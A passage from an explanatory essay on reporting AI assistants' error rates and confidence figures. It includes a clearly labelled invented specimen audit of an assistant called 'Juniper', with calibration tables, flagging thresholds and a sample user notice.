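A confidence figure on each answer would save users from finding the right row. In its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI ranks admitting uncertainty above confidently giving information that may be wrong. It also wants benchmarks to give partial credit for appropriate doubt. The main objection to confidence figures is that many models' figures aren't accurate enough. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, was badly overconfident on the financial questions. Even when the figures are accurate, people disagree about what a percentage means, and most of the displays tested so far haven't improved people's decisions.

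Confidence figures need the same evidence as an advertised error rate. If a company shows "95%" beside millions of answers, it is in effect claiming that about 95% of them are right. It should be able to support that claim for the kind of question the user asked, with a table of results at each level of confidence. A company that shows a figure for each answer therefore still needs to publish its test results.

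Companies have chosen the general warning in practice, for sensible reasons. It is true of every model and task, doesn't go out of date when the model changes, and reaches people who would never open a system card. It also avoids the false precision of a number from an unsuitable test.

But the warning can't help anyone choose between a reliable model and an unreliable one. Willison agreed with the journalist James Vincent that ChatGPT's warnings were ineffective, after a lawyer submitted invented cases to a court despite the notice on every page. TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026) covers a June 2026 research review that also found warning labels may be a weak safeguard. One lawyer's failure doesn't show that everyone ignores the warning, since people who check an answer because of it don't make the news. Still, there is little evidence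 that such warnings work, and a company that has measured its error rates could tell users more.

### A specimen report

In the example report below, the assistant, Juniper, and all its results are invented. The report covers one task, and a company would publish a similar one for each of its assistant's main uses.

| | Juniper 2.1 |
|---|---|
| Task | Questions about household bills and consumer rights in Great Britain |
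| Version | Build of 3 November 2026, default settings |
| Test dates | 10 to 14 November 2026 |
| Tools available | Web search |
| Items tested | 2,000 questions in English, drawn at random from users' requests, one per user |
| Grading | Two advisers graded each response against the rules in force that week, and a third settled disagreements |
| Tester | An outside auditor, paid by the developer |
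| Serious error | One that could cost the user £100 or more, or cause them to miss a legal deadline |
| Not tested | Uploaded documents, long conversations, other languages |

The results have 95% ranges, calculated by the Wilson method:

| | Number | Share | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1,720 of 2,000 questions | 86.0% | 84.4% to 87.5% |
| Wrong | 120 of 2,000 questions | 6.0% | 5.0% to 7.1% |
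| Abstained | 160 of 2,000 questions | 8.0% | 6.9% to 9.3% |
| Wrong, among answers given | 120 of 1,840 answers | 6.5% | 5.5% to 7.7% |
| Seriously wrong, among answers given | 8 of 1,840 answers | 0.4% | 0.2% to 0.9% |
| Right, but left out something important | 86 of 1,720 right answers | 5.0% | 4.1% to 6.1% |

Juniper also gave a confidence figure with each of its 1,840 answers:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Wrong | Error rate (range) | Seriously wrong |
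|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 1,200 | 18 | 1.5% (1.0% to 2.4%) | 1 |
| 80% to 94% | 440 | 42 | 9.5% (7.1% to 12.7%) | 3 |
| Below 80% | 200 | 60 | 30% (24% to 37%) | 4 |

Most of these entries respond to a complaint or proposal about real reports. The two Stanford researchers criticised the Astra card for leaving out the number of test items, and Miller recommends error bars for all evaluations. Liu and colleagues want testers to state what the grader treats as true, which here is the rules in force that week. Pieces' customers would have needed a definition of a serious error, like the one here, to interpret its advertised rate. Drawing the questions from users' own requests avoids the mismatch alleged against Workado, and selecting one per user keeps the items close to independent. The last row of the results separates omissions from falsehoods so that readers don't mistake one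 for the other, as readers of Saturn's audit could.

The developer can use the confidence table to decide which answers to mark as doubtful. If Juniper marked answers below 80% confidence, it would mark 11% of them and catch 60 of the 120 errors. If it marked all answers below 95%, it would mark 35% and catch 102 errors, including seven of the eight serious ones, but users may ignore a mark that appears so often. The higher threshold is probably the better choice for questions about money, because a check usually costs little. In the middle band, where 9.5% of answers are wrong, checking is worthwhile if an error would cost more than about ten times as much as the check.

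With the higher threshold, the notice for ordinary users could read:

> About 1 in 15 of Juniper's answers about bills and consumer rights is wrong. We mark the doubtful ones "Check this". About 1 in 6 of the marked answers is wrong, and about 1 in 70 of the others. Even an unmarked answer can contain a costly mistake, so we recommend opening the source before you pay or sign anything. We tested Juniper in November 2026, with web search.

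The notice starts with the error rate among answers given, because anyone reading it already has an answer. It uses a label instead of a percentage for each answer, since people trusted percentages least. It should appear only with answers about bills and consumer rights. The auditor hadn't tested answers about medicine doses, for example, so the rate wouldn't apply to them.

Nobody knows whether this notice would improve people's decisions, so a company should test it on users before adopting it. The main risk is that people will treat unmarked answers as verified, as they may have done with the unhighlighted words in the experiment on medical questions. The company could compare how often people follow unmarked wrong answers with and without the notice.

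Even 2,000 questions are too few to track serious errors from one version to the next. If Juniper 2.2 made four serious errors instead of eight, the difference could easily be due to chance. The developer could combine results from several tasks, or devote more of its grading to requests where a mistake would do serious harm and publish those results separately. The second approach would find a greater number of serious errors per question graded, but its error rate would not describe ordinary use, and the developer would have to make that clear in the notice.
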